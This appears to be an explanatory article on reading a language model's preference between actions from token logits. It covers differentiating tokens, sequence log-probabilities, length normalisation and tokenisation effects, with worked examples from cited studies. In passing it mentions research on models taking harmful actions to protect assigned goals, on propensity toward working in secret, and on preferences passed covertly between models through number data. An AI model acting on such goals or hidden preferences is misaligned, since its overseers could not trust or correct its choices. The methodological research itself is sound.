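# Measuring a language model's choice of action from token logits: what one differentiating token shows and what it misses

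## What a token reading measures and why researchers use it

A token reading measures which of two actions a language model favours, using the scores the model gives to possible next words, so the model never has to write a reply. The more obvious method is to let the model act many times and count how often it takes each action. Researchers often use token readings to check whether further training has changed what a model is inclined to do. A reading takes very little compute and detects shifts too small to show up in a modest number of replies.

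### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or a space joined to a letter, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them (50,304 for the small Pythia models that appear below). For any text so far, the model computes one number per vocabulary token, the token's logit. Logits are raw scores and can be negative. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities that sum to one. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it like this, with $u_i$ for the logit of token $i$ and $V$ for the vocabulary:

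$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j \in V} e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which is set by whoever runs the model. As $\tau$ falls toward zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit, and as $\tau$ grows, the probabilities even out. Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the logits unchanged. To generate text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. One run of the model over a text is called a forward pass.

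The probability of a longer string follows from the chain rule: multiply together the probability of each token given everything before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum, the string's sequence log-probability. For a prompt $x$ and tokens $t_1 \dots t_n$,

$$\log P(t_1 \dots t_n \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(t_k \mid x, t_1 \dots t_{k-1})$$

Suppose a prompt describes a control panel, and the model may write "press the red button" or "press the blue button". These are the two action strings. If each word is one token, the red string has four terms (leaving out the prompt, which they all share):

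$$\log P(\text{press}) + \log P(\text{the} \mid \text{press}) + \log P(\text{red} \mid \text{press the}) + \log P(\text{button} \mid \text{press the red})$$

The first two terms are the same for the blue string, because "press the" is a shared prefix. The strings first differ at the third token, so "red" and "blue" are the differentiating tokens. After either colour, "button" is almost certain, though a researcher who scores whole strings still has to include its probability. A token reading uses only the third position. The researcher starts the model's reply with "press the", runs one forward pass and compares the logits of "red" and "blue".

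### Why the rest of the vocabulary drops out

At temperature 1 the comparison has a simple meaning. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so it cancels when one divides them:

$$\frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{blue})} = \frac{e^{u_{\text{red}}}}{e^{u_{\text{blue}}}} = e^{\,u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{blue}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log \frac{P(\text{red})}{P(\text{blue})} = u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{blue}}$$

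At a temperature of 1, the logit difference is the log of the odds of red against blue, and it does not depend on any other token's logit. With logits of 15.2 and 14.1, the difference is 1.1, so red is $e^{1.1} \approx 3$ times as likely as blue. At any other temperature $\tau$, the log odds are the difference divided by $\tau$. This is the conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s to infer how much people value options from what they choose. Buchanan and Foster point out that with an open model, researchers can read the gap in value directly from the logits instead of inferring it.

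A single logit, such as 15.2 for "red", is meaningful only in comparison with other logits, because adding 5 to every logit changes no probability. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses "logit difference" in another sense, for the change in a single token's logit from one model to another. For example, the logit of "cake" is 2.94 higher on average in a model fine-tuned on material about baking cakes. Below, "logit difference" always means the difference between two tokens' logits at one position in one model.

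Because of the cancellation, the ratio doesn't show how likely the model is to write either word. The ratio is three to one whether red and blue have probabilities of 60% and 20% or of 0.06% and 0.02%, but in the second case the model almost never writes either. For this reason Buchanan and Foster, who had models choose between two investment portfolios by answering "A" or "B", also added up the probability of the allowed letters. The total was more than 0.999 for several models but only 0.758 for Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens.

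### Fine-tunes and the question they raise

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing base model on new data, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. Some parts of training are random, such as the initial values of some weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these random parts, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce somewhat different models.

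Researchers usually want to know whether a particular training run made the model more inclined to one action. Say a researcher fine-tunes a base model on safety manuals and suspects that it now leans toward the blue button. The natural comparison is with a control model, fine-tuned the same way on text unrelated to safety. The researcher averages the logit difference between blue and red over many prompts for each model, then subtracts the control's average from the safety-trained model's to get the preference gap. If blue leads red by an average of 1.4 in the safety-trained model and 1.1 in the control, the gap is 0.3, and the odds of blue are $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ times as high in the safety-trained model.

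Researchers can also answer this sort of question by counting replies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a research note on the forum LessWrong, describes reinforcement learning on the model Kimi K2.6 in games against a copy of itself, where training rewarded defection. The experimenters asked the model before and after training which theory of rational choice is correct. On one question, it sided with causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, in 118 of 997 replies before training (11.8%) and 253 of 998 after (25.4%). This is a shift of about 0.93 in log-odds, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.24 in either direction. Two thousand replies were plenty to detect a shift of this size but would not have been enough to detect a shift of 0.1.

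### Three things called preference

In this literature, "preference" can mean at least three measurable things, and they can give different results. Suppose a model has to choose between a red button and a blue one. A token reading compares the logits of "red" and "blue" after the words "press the". A stated answer is the model's reply when a researcher asks which button it would rather press. Sampled behaviour is how often the model presses each button when it is connected to a working panel and generates freely.

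A model's stated answers don't reliably predict its behaviour. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed 18 models carrying out 86 everyday tasks and classified their behaviour along 23 dimensions, such as when a model asks the user a question. They also asked models how they typically behave, and the self-reports matched the most common observed behaviour on roughly half of the dimensions.

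Researchers disagree about which model responses count as stated answers and which count as behaviour. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a stated preference is a choice between two abstract values ("Which is more important to uphold") and a revealed preference is the action a model picks in a written dilemma. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object to calling a choice "revealed" when the case is hypothetical. In their experiments, 20 models named one of two tasks on the first line of the reply and then had to start doing it. The objection seems right for models that only pick an action in a story, since they are still giving a stated answer, though to a longer prompt.

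A token reading can measure either a stated answer or a step in behaviour, depending on the text before it. After the question "Which button would you rather press?", it gives the probability of a stated answer. After "press the" in the transcript of an agent at work, it gives the probability of an action, provided the model would have written "press the" without being given those words. If the model would normally have reasoned for a page first, the probability may be different after that reasoning. Buchanan and Foster accept this limit and describe what they measure as the default preference a model has before it reasons. Experiments are needed to find out whether an answer token predicts the action that comes after it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) approaches this question by inserting each possible answer in turn and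 sampling what follows.

### Why researchers read tokens instead of counting

Cost comes first for most people. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of agents that have to settle on one of two words. Two agents meet, each names a word, and both gain points if the words match. An agent remembers at most its last five meetings, so its memory can be in 1,365 different states. Flint and colleagues wrote each state into a prompt that fixes where in the reply the word must come, took the logits of the two allowed words at that place, and stored the resulting probabilities in a table. The simulated agents then drew their words from the table. In a group of 10,000 one round amounts to 20,000 choices, and a simulation could last 1,000 rounds, so generating every reply was out of the question. (They did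 check the table against direct generation in smaller experiments and report close agreement.)

Counting behaviour also tends to require a judge, a person or model that classifies each reply. Song and colleagues had a judge model label 4,644 recorded task runs three times each on 23 dimensions, for a total of about 320,000 judgments. When a majority of human annotators agreed on a label, the judge they chose gave the same label 83.5% of the time.

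A model used as a judge can fail outright. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) tested whether a steering vector found in a small model would steer a larger one. A steering vector is a direction added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way. In one experiment, they sampled replies to harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 grade them. When asked whether a reply was a refusal, GPT-4.1 answered no whatever the reply contained, so they had it rate harmlessness instead. Their other experiment needed no judge because it used questions with two fixed answers, such as whether the model would endorse a statement about working in secret. They defined the model's "propensity" as the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, and computed it for every question at a range of steering strengths. On most tasks, the small model's vector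 changed the propensity in much the same way as a vector found in the larger model itself.

Reading logits also avoids sampling error. If a model presses the red button half the time, an estimate from 15 replies has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and one from 1,000 replies still has a standard error of 1.6 points. The same weights and prompt always give the same logits, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. This advantage requires access to the logits. Buchanan and Foster ran one forward pass per pair of portfolios for models with public weights, but they had to repeat each query 20 to 50 times, depending on the test, for the Claude and GPT-4o models, whose providers exposed no probabilities to them. Reading logits also removes sampling error only within each prompt, so an average over prompts still depends on which prompts the researcher wrote.

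For fine-tunes, the main advantage of a token reading is its sensitivity. Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked models whether actions in short moral scenarios were acceptable, and compared the total probability of "Acceptable" and "Yes" with that of "Unacceptable" and "No", in upper and lower case. Pooling spellings is common; *Counting on Thinking* (2026) does it for single letters, with and without a space in front. In 59% of Shi's scenarios, "Acceptable" had a probability below 0.1. At very low probabilities, a large change in log-odds is a small change in probability. Going from −6 to −4, for example, raises an answer's probability from 0.25% to 1.8%, which hardly anyone would notice by counting answers. Shi found that steering one of the models moved the log-odds by 2.03 on average for one class of scenario, but overall accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 65.0%. The reading detected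 a change that had mostly not reached the answers, which may or may not be a strength, depending on what the researcher wants to know.

The closest published example with actual fine-tunes is *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). They gave a "teacher" model a preference for some animal, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on the numbers alone. To see whether the preference carried over, they measured the probability of the animal's name as the next token on prompts about preferences. They measured the same probability on arithmetic and general-knowledge prompts, where an animal would be out of place, in case training had made the word more likely everywhere. They also trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference.

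When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students ended up above the highest control, typically by 35 percentage points, which is a large enough difference to find by counting replies. When the two differed in both initial weights and data order, only 19% did, and the typical rise among those was 0.8 points. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 1.8% by counting takes more than 3,000 replies from each model. That condition alone had about 26,000 students, so an experiment on that scale would have been impractical without token readings.

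Buchanan and Foster instead used fine-tuning to install a known preference, then checked whether the token reading recovered it. They trained Llama 3.1 8B toward two levels of risk aversion, 0.0001 and 0.0045 on their scale, and the estimates from the logits on new portfolios were 0.000087 and 0.00456. These are close to the targets, although each is off by about four of the reported standard errors. The test was also an easy one, because the training directly adjusted the logit difference that they later measured. Training on ordinary documents, like the safety manuals, doesn't directly target the two tokens.

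In all of these experiments the answer is a single word or letter. None of them measures an action several tokens long at a middle or final token, as a researcher would have to with the red and blue buttons.

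## Which tokens of an action to score

When the answer is a single word, there is only one place to read it. An action several tokens long offers several places, and several ways to combine them. Take "press the red button" and "press the blue button" again, with one token per word. A researcher could compare:

- the first tokens, which are "press" in both strings, so the result is always a tie
- the first tokens at which the strings differ, "red" and "blue"
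- the last tokens, which are "button" after "red" and "button" after "blue"
- the sequence log-probabilities, which add up all four tokens of each string
- those sums divided by the number of tokens, or by the number of words (both are four here, but they often differ)

The sequence log-probability is the standard for checking the other scores, because only it gives the probability that the model writes the whole action. The others either take less compute or are meant to correct a bias in it, and any of them can give a different action the highest score.

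### When one token is enough

Call the two action strings $a$ and $b$, with $m$ and $n$ tokens, and suppose they first differ at token $k$. The shared prefix and the softmax denominator at token $k$ both cancel from the ratio, as they did for "red" and "blue", although the prefix still determines how often the model gets as far as the choice. At temperature 1 this leaves

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P(b\mid x)} = \big(u_{a_k}-u_{b_k}\big) + \Big(\sum_{j=k+1}^{m}\log P(a_j\mid x,a_{<j}) - \sum_{j=k+1}^{n}\log P(b_j\mid x,b_{<j})\Big)$$

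The first bracket is the logit difference at the differentiating token. The second bracket, the remainder, covers every token after it.

If two action strings differ only in their last token, as "press button A" and "press button B" do, there is no remainder, and the logit difference equals the full log-ratio. Scoring the first differing token and scoring the last token are then the same measurement.

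If the strings continue after the differentiating token, the logit difference is accurate only to the extent that the remainder is small. If the rest of each string has a probability of at least 0.95 once the model has written that token, the remainder lies between −0.051 and 0.051. That is small next to a logit difference of 1.1, but it could hide a preference gap of 0.05 if the remainder changes between the control model and the safety-trained one. If "button" is exactly as likely after each colour in the control model as in the safety-trained one, the remainder cancels when the researcher subtracts.

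In constrained decoding, a program rules out every token that could not lead to a permitted action. If two actions are permitted, only one continuation is left after the first token where they differ, so later tokens don't affect the choice. The logit difference at that first differing token therefore gives the exact log odds of the two actions, however unlikely the later tokens would have been without the constraint.

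### Why last tokens mislead

When two action strings differ before their last tokens, each last token follows a different text. Comparing the logits of those last tokens therefore does not measure a preference between the actions.

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) fine-tuned models to accept more false claims when the claims came in a particular style, such as an appeal to authority. The models label each claim SUPPORTS or REFUTES, which the Llama tokeniser splits into S-UPPORT-S and REF-UTES.

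To take some illustrative numbers, suppose the model gives "S" a probability of 0.60, then "UPPORT" 0.95 and the final "S" 0.999. Suppose it gives "REF" 0.30 and then "UTES" 0.999. The full log-ratio is

$$\log\frac{0.60\times 0.95\times 0.999}{0.30\times 0.999}=\log\frac{0.569}{0.300}\approx 0.64$$

so SUPPORTS is about 1.9 times as likely as REFUTES. The first tokens alone give $\log(0.60/0.30)\approx 0.69$, which is close, and the remainder of −0.05 makes up the difference. The last tokens both have a probability of 0.999, so their log-ratio is zero. It would still be zero if the model favoured REFUTES by 99 to 1. Once the model has written "SUPPORT" or "REF", it has made its judgement, and the last token only finishes a spelling.

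Subtracting the raw logits of the last tokens is even worse, because logits are comparable only between candidates for the same position in the same text. A token's logit is its log-probability plus the log of the softmax denominator at its position, and the two last tokens have different denominators. For example, the final "S" might have a logit of 24 and "UTES" a logit of 19 when both have a probability of 0.999. The difference of 5 would look like an overwhelming preference, but it would come entirely from the denominators.

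De Lima and colleagues score each label by its sequence log-probability. They also check that the model's first word is one of the two labels and that the calculation stops where the word ends. The second check matters because one action string can be the beginning of another, as "press the button" is of "press the button twice". In that case there is no differentiating token, and the longer string can never be more probable. A researcher has to score something that ends the action, such as a full stop or a line break, as part of both strings.

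### What a first token includes

De Lima and colleagues found a few cases in which the most likely first token belongs to one label but the most likely full label is the other, so they also record first-token probabilities as an audit. Hypothetically, if "S" has a probability of 0.40 and "REF" has 0.35, SUPPORTS leads on the first token. But if "UPPORT" follows "S" with a probability of only 0.80, and the rest of REFUTES is nearly certain after "REF", the full labels come to 0.32 for SUPPORTS and 0.35 for REFUTES. This can happen because many words begin with "S", and its probability includes all of them.

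A token's probability is the total probability of everything the model might write that starts with that token. Comparing the first tokens of two actions therefore compares two sets of possible strings, and the action of interest may account for only a small part of its set's probability.

First-token scoring comes from multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two ways it can fail even on these tests. The model may start with a token that isn't one of the answer letters, as in "I believe the answer is A". Or it may start with a valid letter that isn't meant as an answer, as when "A" is the article at the start of a sentence.

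With longer labels, the most common obstacle is that some begin the same way. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, needed a model's probability for every label in a set to correct its confidence. When each label is a single, distinct token, they read the probabilities from the next-token logits. But a bank's customer-service labels may include card_arrived and card_declined, which share a beginning. They arrange such labels in a trie, a tree in which each path from the root to a tip spells out the tokens of one label. They then run the model at successive points of the tree to get the probability of each complete label without rescoring the shared beginning every time.

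*Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (2025) scores only the first token of each label when no two labels share it, which was a good approximation in practice. When labels do share a first token, the method uses the shortest prefix that distinguishes each label from all the others. That prefix depends on the whole list of labels. For example, adding "pull the lever" to the two buttons creates an earlier split, between "press" and "pull". The probabilities at that split compare the lever with both buttons together, so a researcher who wants to compare it with the red button alone has to multiply the probability of "press" by that of "red".

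### How agent researchers score actions

Researchers who train language models as agents often have to turn token probabilities into one action from a fixed list. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) put the small model Flan-T5 into a text version of a grid game with six commands: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. They could have let the model write freely, but then someone would have had to decide which command an unexpected sentence stood for. They could also have added a new output layer with one number per command, which would have needed only one forward pass per move but would not have used what the model had already learned about which words come next.

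Their method, GLAM, instead takes the product of each command's token probabilities, $P(a\mid x)$, and rescales the products so that they sum to one over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of commands:

$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{P(a\mid x)}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}}P(a'\mid x)}$$

The software then draws a command from these probabilities. Scoring the commands takes a forward pass for each one at every move, and Carta and colleagues spread these passes over several copies of the model.

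A product of probabilities penalises long actions, because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. GLAM's commands are all short and about the same length, so the penalty had little effect. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, had a harder case. Their agent, built on the model LLaMA-7B, worked in a kitchen game and a simulated household, with actions from "take the bowl" (four tokens) to "put the tomato on the cutting board" (eight). Their system, TWOSOME, divides the sequence log-probability by the number of tokens $N_a$ or the number of words $W_a$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

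$$s_{\text{token}}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid x)}{N_a},\qquad s_{\text{word}}(a)=\frac{\log P(a\mid x)}{W_a}$$

Tan and colleagues prefer to divide an action's summed log probability by its number of words rather than tokens, because dividing by tokens can raise an action's score just because the tokeniser splits a word. LLaMA's tokeniser splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" was usually between 0 and 20%, depending on the situation, but "op" then followed with a probability of 90 to 99%, since no other word in the description of the scene started with "ch". The second token therefore barely lowers the sum but adds one to the token count, which improves the token-normalised score of "chop".

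They also published the probability of every token, so the readings can be compared on a real model. In the table, the agent is starting a task to make a tomato salad, with a tomato on the table and nothing in its hands. The first two columns of numbers are token probabilities. The other three show each action's share of the choice, each under a different way of scoring whole strings. The table omits two actions that together make up less than 1%.

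| Action | First token | Last token | Sum | Sum ÷ tokens | Sum ÷ words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the tomato | 13.73% | 98.87% | 55.24% | 48.34% | 49.61% |
| take the bowl | 14.81% | 99.72% | 44.66% | 37.87% | 33.61% |
| walk to the cutting board | 0.06% | 96.56% | 0.09% | 13.33% | 16.56% |

"Take" is slightly more likely than "pick" as the first token, but "pick up the tomato" is more likely than "take the bowl" as a whole string, because the model continues "pick" with "up the tomato" 16% of the time and "take" with "the bowl" only 12% of the time. The last tokens, "ato" and "l", complete the words "tomato" and "bowl" and are nearly certain in any situation.

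Two steps later, the agent is at the cutting board with an unchopped tomato on it, and the first-token log-ratio is much further from the full-string log-ratio. "Pick" is 2.5 times as likely as "ch", a log-ratio of 0.91, but the full strings "pick up the tomato" and "chop the tomato" are almost tied, with a log-ratio of 0.01. There are many things to pick up, and the model continues with "tomato" only 31% of the time after "pick up the", compared with 89% after "chop the".

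Scoring the whole string has a weakness of its own, because it measures only one wording of the action. Tan and colleagues worded two actions that were useless in the opening scene as "serve nothing" and "chop nothing" to make them improbable. "Serve" alone had a probability of 4.65%, but adding "nothing" reduced the action's share to 0.01%. They also report that leaving out an article, as in "pick up tomato", makes the probability of "tomato" extremely low. Carta and colleagues found that wording still mattered after training. The agent's success rate fell by 87% when they replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward". If a model could express the same action in several ways, a researcher can add the probabilities of the wordings before taking the ratio, as Shi did with "Acceptable" and "Yes".

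### What normalisation costs

A normalised score is not the log-probability of the action. Exponentiating the per-token score gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is not the probability of any event. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that, of three common ways of scoring answers, only the unnormalised sum gives true probabilities. One of the other two subtracts the log-probability that the answer has without the question, and can produce "probabilities" above 1.

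In the table, dividing each action's log-probability by its number of tokens raises "walk to the cutting board" from 0.09% to 13.33%. That action and "pick up the tomato" both have five tokens, so there is no length bias between them to correct, yet the odds in favour of "pick up the tomato" drop from more than 600 to 1 to less than 4 to 1. This happens because when two actions both have $N$ tokens, dividing by $N$ also divides their log-ratio by $N$, which has the same effect as choosing between whole actions at a temperature of $N$.

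When the actions differ in length, the choice of score can also reverse their order. At the next step of the salad task, with the tomato already in the agent's hand, the plain sums favour "take the bowl" over "pick up the tomato" by more than two to one, but both normalised scores rank "pick up the tomato" higher.

*Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) reports an especially clear case of overcorrection in grammar tests of small models. Some singular verbs took two tokens while their plurals took one. After the early stages of training, the average log-probability per token was always higher for these singulars than for their plurals. TWOSOME's point about spelling probably explains this. If the singular's first token has a probability of 0.10 and its second 0.99, their geometric mean is 0.31. The singular then scores higher than a plural with a probability of 0.30, although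 the model is three times as likely to write the plural.

The argument for normalisation is that it makes training more stable, and Tan and colleagues' results on four tasks are good evidence for this. Agents trained with either form of normalisation reached a 100% success rate on all four. Without it, agents reached 100% on two tasks and averaged 67% on the other two, with a spread across three training runs that fits two complete successes and one complete failure. Agents trained with word normalisation also learned faster in the kitchen game than those trained with token normalisation. Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MARFT*, adopted both forms for training teams of agents, whose outputs can be anything from a short answer to a long chain of reasoning. But none of this shows that the normalised score is closer to what a model would do if it wrote its own commands. TWOSOME's software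 draws actions from the normalised scores, so that agent sets off for the cutting board 13% or 17% of the time, whereas the same model writing its own commands would almost never do so.

Benchmark questions have right answers, so researchers can check which normalisation produces better scores. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) finds that dividing by the number of characters often works better than dividing by the number of tokens on two common tests, but not for every way of training the model. Qian and colleagues compared scoring methods on 26 small models, judging them by how steadily scores rose during training, how far scores were from chance and how consistently they ranked the models. Dividing by characters did best, but won only 55% of the comparisons. Studies of preference, such as the choice between the red and blue buttons, have no right answer, so none of these criteria applies.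 A researcher who tried several normalisations and kept the one with the clearest result would also be choosing the finding.

Length needs less correction when comparing fine-tunes. Both models score the same two strings, so any length penalty that is the same in both cancels out of the preference gap. Dividing by length introduces a distortion, because the same change in log-probability then counts for less in a longer action. If fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a three-token action by 0.3 and leaves a two-token alternative unchanged, the plain sums show a gap of 0.3 and the per-token scores a gap of 0.1. If the two-token action had risen by 0.3 instead, the per-token scores would have shown a gap of 0.15.

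The best way to handle unequal length is to word the answers so that they have the same number of tokens. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) does this with answers such as "16-bit", which also share a format, so it can compare summed log-probabilities without normalising them. Where the wording is fixed and the lengths differ, a researcher can report both summed and length-normalised scores, as *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) does for a science test. It also helps to report scores for answer labels separately from scores for full answers. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) does so because it uses the two kinds of score in different experiments to test different predictions.

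### A rule for choosing

The right measure depends on how the system turns text into an action. If a program samples actions from a score, as in GLAM and TWOSOME, researchers should use that score. If a program blocks everything except two permitted actions, the logit difference at the first differing token measures the choice exactly. If the model writes freely, the right measure is the sequence log-probability, and a single token approximates it well only when the other tokens contribute little.

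When the model writes freely, the researcher should split both action strings with the model's own tokeniser and find the first token at which they differ. The researcher should then compute the remainder, which is what the later tokens add to the difference in log-probability, on a sample of prompts in every model being compared. The logit difference at the first differing token is enough if the remainder is small relative to the effect of interest, or if it barely changes between models and only the difference in preference between them matters. Otherwise the researcher should sum the log-probabilities from that token to the end of each action, including whatever marks the end. Comparing only the last tokens is safe only when everything before them is identical. If the researcher can choose the wording of the actions, most of these problems can be avoided by using strings with the same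 number of tokens that differ only in the last one.

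## How tokenisation changes the reading

A one-letter answer can correspond to more than one token. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a leading space, is token 423. The model gives each token its own logit, so if a researcher reads the logit for one when the model would write the other, the result may be largely unrelated to the model's answer.

### One visible answer, several tokens

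Most tokenisers attach a space to the word after it, so a common word tends to have one token with a leading space and another without. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) gives an example from the model Qwen3-8B, where the natural token is "leaf" after an opening quotation mark but may be " leaf" mid-sentence. Capitalised forms double the count again, so "yes" can easily have four possible tokens. A plural may have its own token, or it may be the singular's token followed by "s", in which case the probability of the singular's token already includes the plural.

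A model can also split one word in more than one way. In more than 11,000 trials, Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, asked open models to replace marked words in news articles. In some trials the model wrote the same word again in different tokens. "Unbelievable", for example, can be the single token 66917 or the three tokens "un", "bel" and "ievable". The exact probability of a word is the sum over all its splits, but most researchers score only the split the tokeniser produces.

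Vocabularies also differ between models. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how 11 models split the options " 1" to " 5". GPT-2 and three Flan models have a different first token for each option. The other seven, including three Qwen3 models and Mistral 7B, start every option with the same space token. A script that scores each option by its first token would therefore compare the five options on GPT-2 but give them all the same score on Qwen3.

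### The space after "Answer:"

Prompts for multiple-choice tests often end in "Answer:", and a program then compares the next-token probabilities of the option letters. There are two conventions for the space that normally follows the colon:

- The prompt ends in "Answer: ", with the space, and the program compares "A" with "B".
- The prompt ends in "Answer:" and the program compares " A" with " B".

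The space between "Answer:" and the letter can go in the prompt or in the answer token. If it is in the prompt, the answer token is identical to the letter's token in the list of options, whereas if it is in the answer token, the text is split the way the tokeniser would split "Answer: D" as a whole. Published studies use both conventions, and the choice in Lighteval, a widely used evaluation program, varies by dataset.

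Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense compared the two in 2025 in *Mind the Gap*, which has only its title in common with the 2026 study of stated and revealed values. They ran 15 models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters on MMLU, a test of 14,042 questions from 57 fields, and on five other multiple-choice datasets. They measured accuracy and calibration error. For calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by the model's confidence, took the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by bin size. Five of the 15 models show the range of results on MMLU (all figures are percentages):

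| Model | Accuracy, space in prompt | Accuracy, space in answer token | Calibration error, space in prompt | Calibration error, space in answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |

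All 15 models were more accurate on MMLU when the space was in the answer token rather than the prompt. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 points and were statistically significant for 13 models. Calibration error fell for 12. Moving the space from the prompt to the answer token also changed the top-ranked model from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to Qwen 2.5 72B.

The largest shift on any dataset was 11.7 points, when Qwen 2.5 72B went from 63.3% to 75.0%. The full results list this under TruthfulQA, although the paper's text attributes it to HellaSwag. In further tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the gain persisted with five worked examples in the prompt, in five other languages and with the options reshuffled. When the model reasoned before answering, the gain shrank to half a point and was not significant.

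With numbered options, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21% under both conventions. Its tokeniser splits " 1" into a space and "1", so the program reads the same token after the same text in either case. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested numbers only on this model, and the result should not extend to GPT-2, which has a single token for " 1".

*Mind the Gap* recommends putting the space in the answer token, mostly because this gives more right answers. That reason doesn't apply to a study of preferences, where neither the red button nor the blue one is correct. The finding that the probabilities depend on the convention still applies. The calibration results are probably more relevant here than the accuracy results, since a logit difference measures how strongly a model favours an answer as well as which one it favours. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose by less than two points while calibration error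 fell by three quarters, so the confidences must have changed a good deal even where the chosen letter stayed the same. The argument based on how the tokeniser normally splits text also applies, because it concerns what the model is likely to write, not whether the answer is right.

### Why word probabilities can add up to more than one

Leading spaces cause another problem when the answer is a word. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) proves that if each word's probability is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, the total over all words can be more than one. Suppose a model is certain to write the token " mat" next, and then certain to write "ron". The product is 1 for "mat" and 1 × 1 = 1 for "matron", so the two words together have a probability of 2.

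The token " mat" doesn't show whether the word ends there, so "matron" can never score higher than "mat", even after "I was a", where "matron" makes more sense. A tokeniser that marked the ends of words would avoid this error, but those of GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral all mark the beginnings.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction independently. Let $B$ be the set of tokens that start a new word, together with the token that ends the text. For a word $w$ with tokens $t_1 \dots t_n$ after a prompt $x$,

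$$P(w\mid x)=P(t_1\dots t_n\mid x)\cdot\frac{\sum_{s\in B}P(s\mid x,t_1\dots t_n)}{\sum_{s\in B}P(s\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the word stops after its last token. The denominator is the probability that a new word starts at this point in the text, and is often close to 1.

Suppose that after "I was a" a new word is certain to start, and " mat" has a probability of 0.10. After " mat", "ron" has a probability of 0.70, and otherwise a new word begins. Without the correction, "mat" gets 0.10 and "matron" gets 0.07. These add up to 0.17, although the model starts with " mat" only 10% of the time. The correction multiplies the 0.10 for "mat" by 0.30, the probability that a new word begins next, which gives 0.03. If the word always ends after "ron", "matron" keeps its 0.07, and the total is 0.10, the probability of " mat".

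For two actions after the same prompt, the denominator cancels from the ratio, so the correction depends only on the probability that each word ends. The sequence log-probability of "press the red button" already includes this probability for "red", because " button" starts a new word. The correction matters when the action stops at the colour. If the model might write "press redial", split into " red" and "ial", the probability of "redial" counts toward red until the researcher applies the correction. A full stop after "red" also ends the word but has no leading space, so it belongs in $B$ if the researcher wants "press red." to count.

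The correction needs no extra forward pass, and its effect has usually been small. Pimentel and Meister reran two kinds of earlier analysis, on reading times and on word lengths. The measured quantities changed by statistically significant amounts, but the conclusions held. Oh and Schuler report that the largest errors occur next to points where a space is unlikely, such as where the model expects a comma.

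### Adding up the spellings

If several tokens express the same answer, a researcher can add their probabilities before taking the ratio. Shi did this in the study of moral judgments, with four spellings on each side:

$$D=\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}}P(t\mid x)-\log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{U}}P(t\mid x)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of spellings of "Acceptable" and "Yes", and $\mathcal{U}$ that of "Unacceptable" and "No".

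Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.02, "No" 0.30 and "no" 0.15. The capitalised pair has a log-ratio of 0.29 in favour of yes, and the lower-case pair has a log-ratio of 2.01 in favour of no. Adding the probabilities of both forms of each answer gives 0.42 for yes and 0.45 for no, a log-ratio of 0.07 in favour of no. A researcher who read only one pair could report a mild preference for yes or a strong one for no, when the model is close to indifferent.

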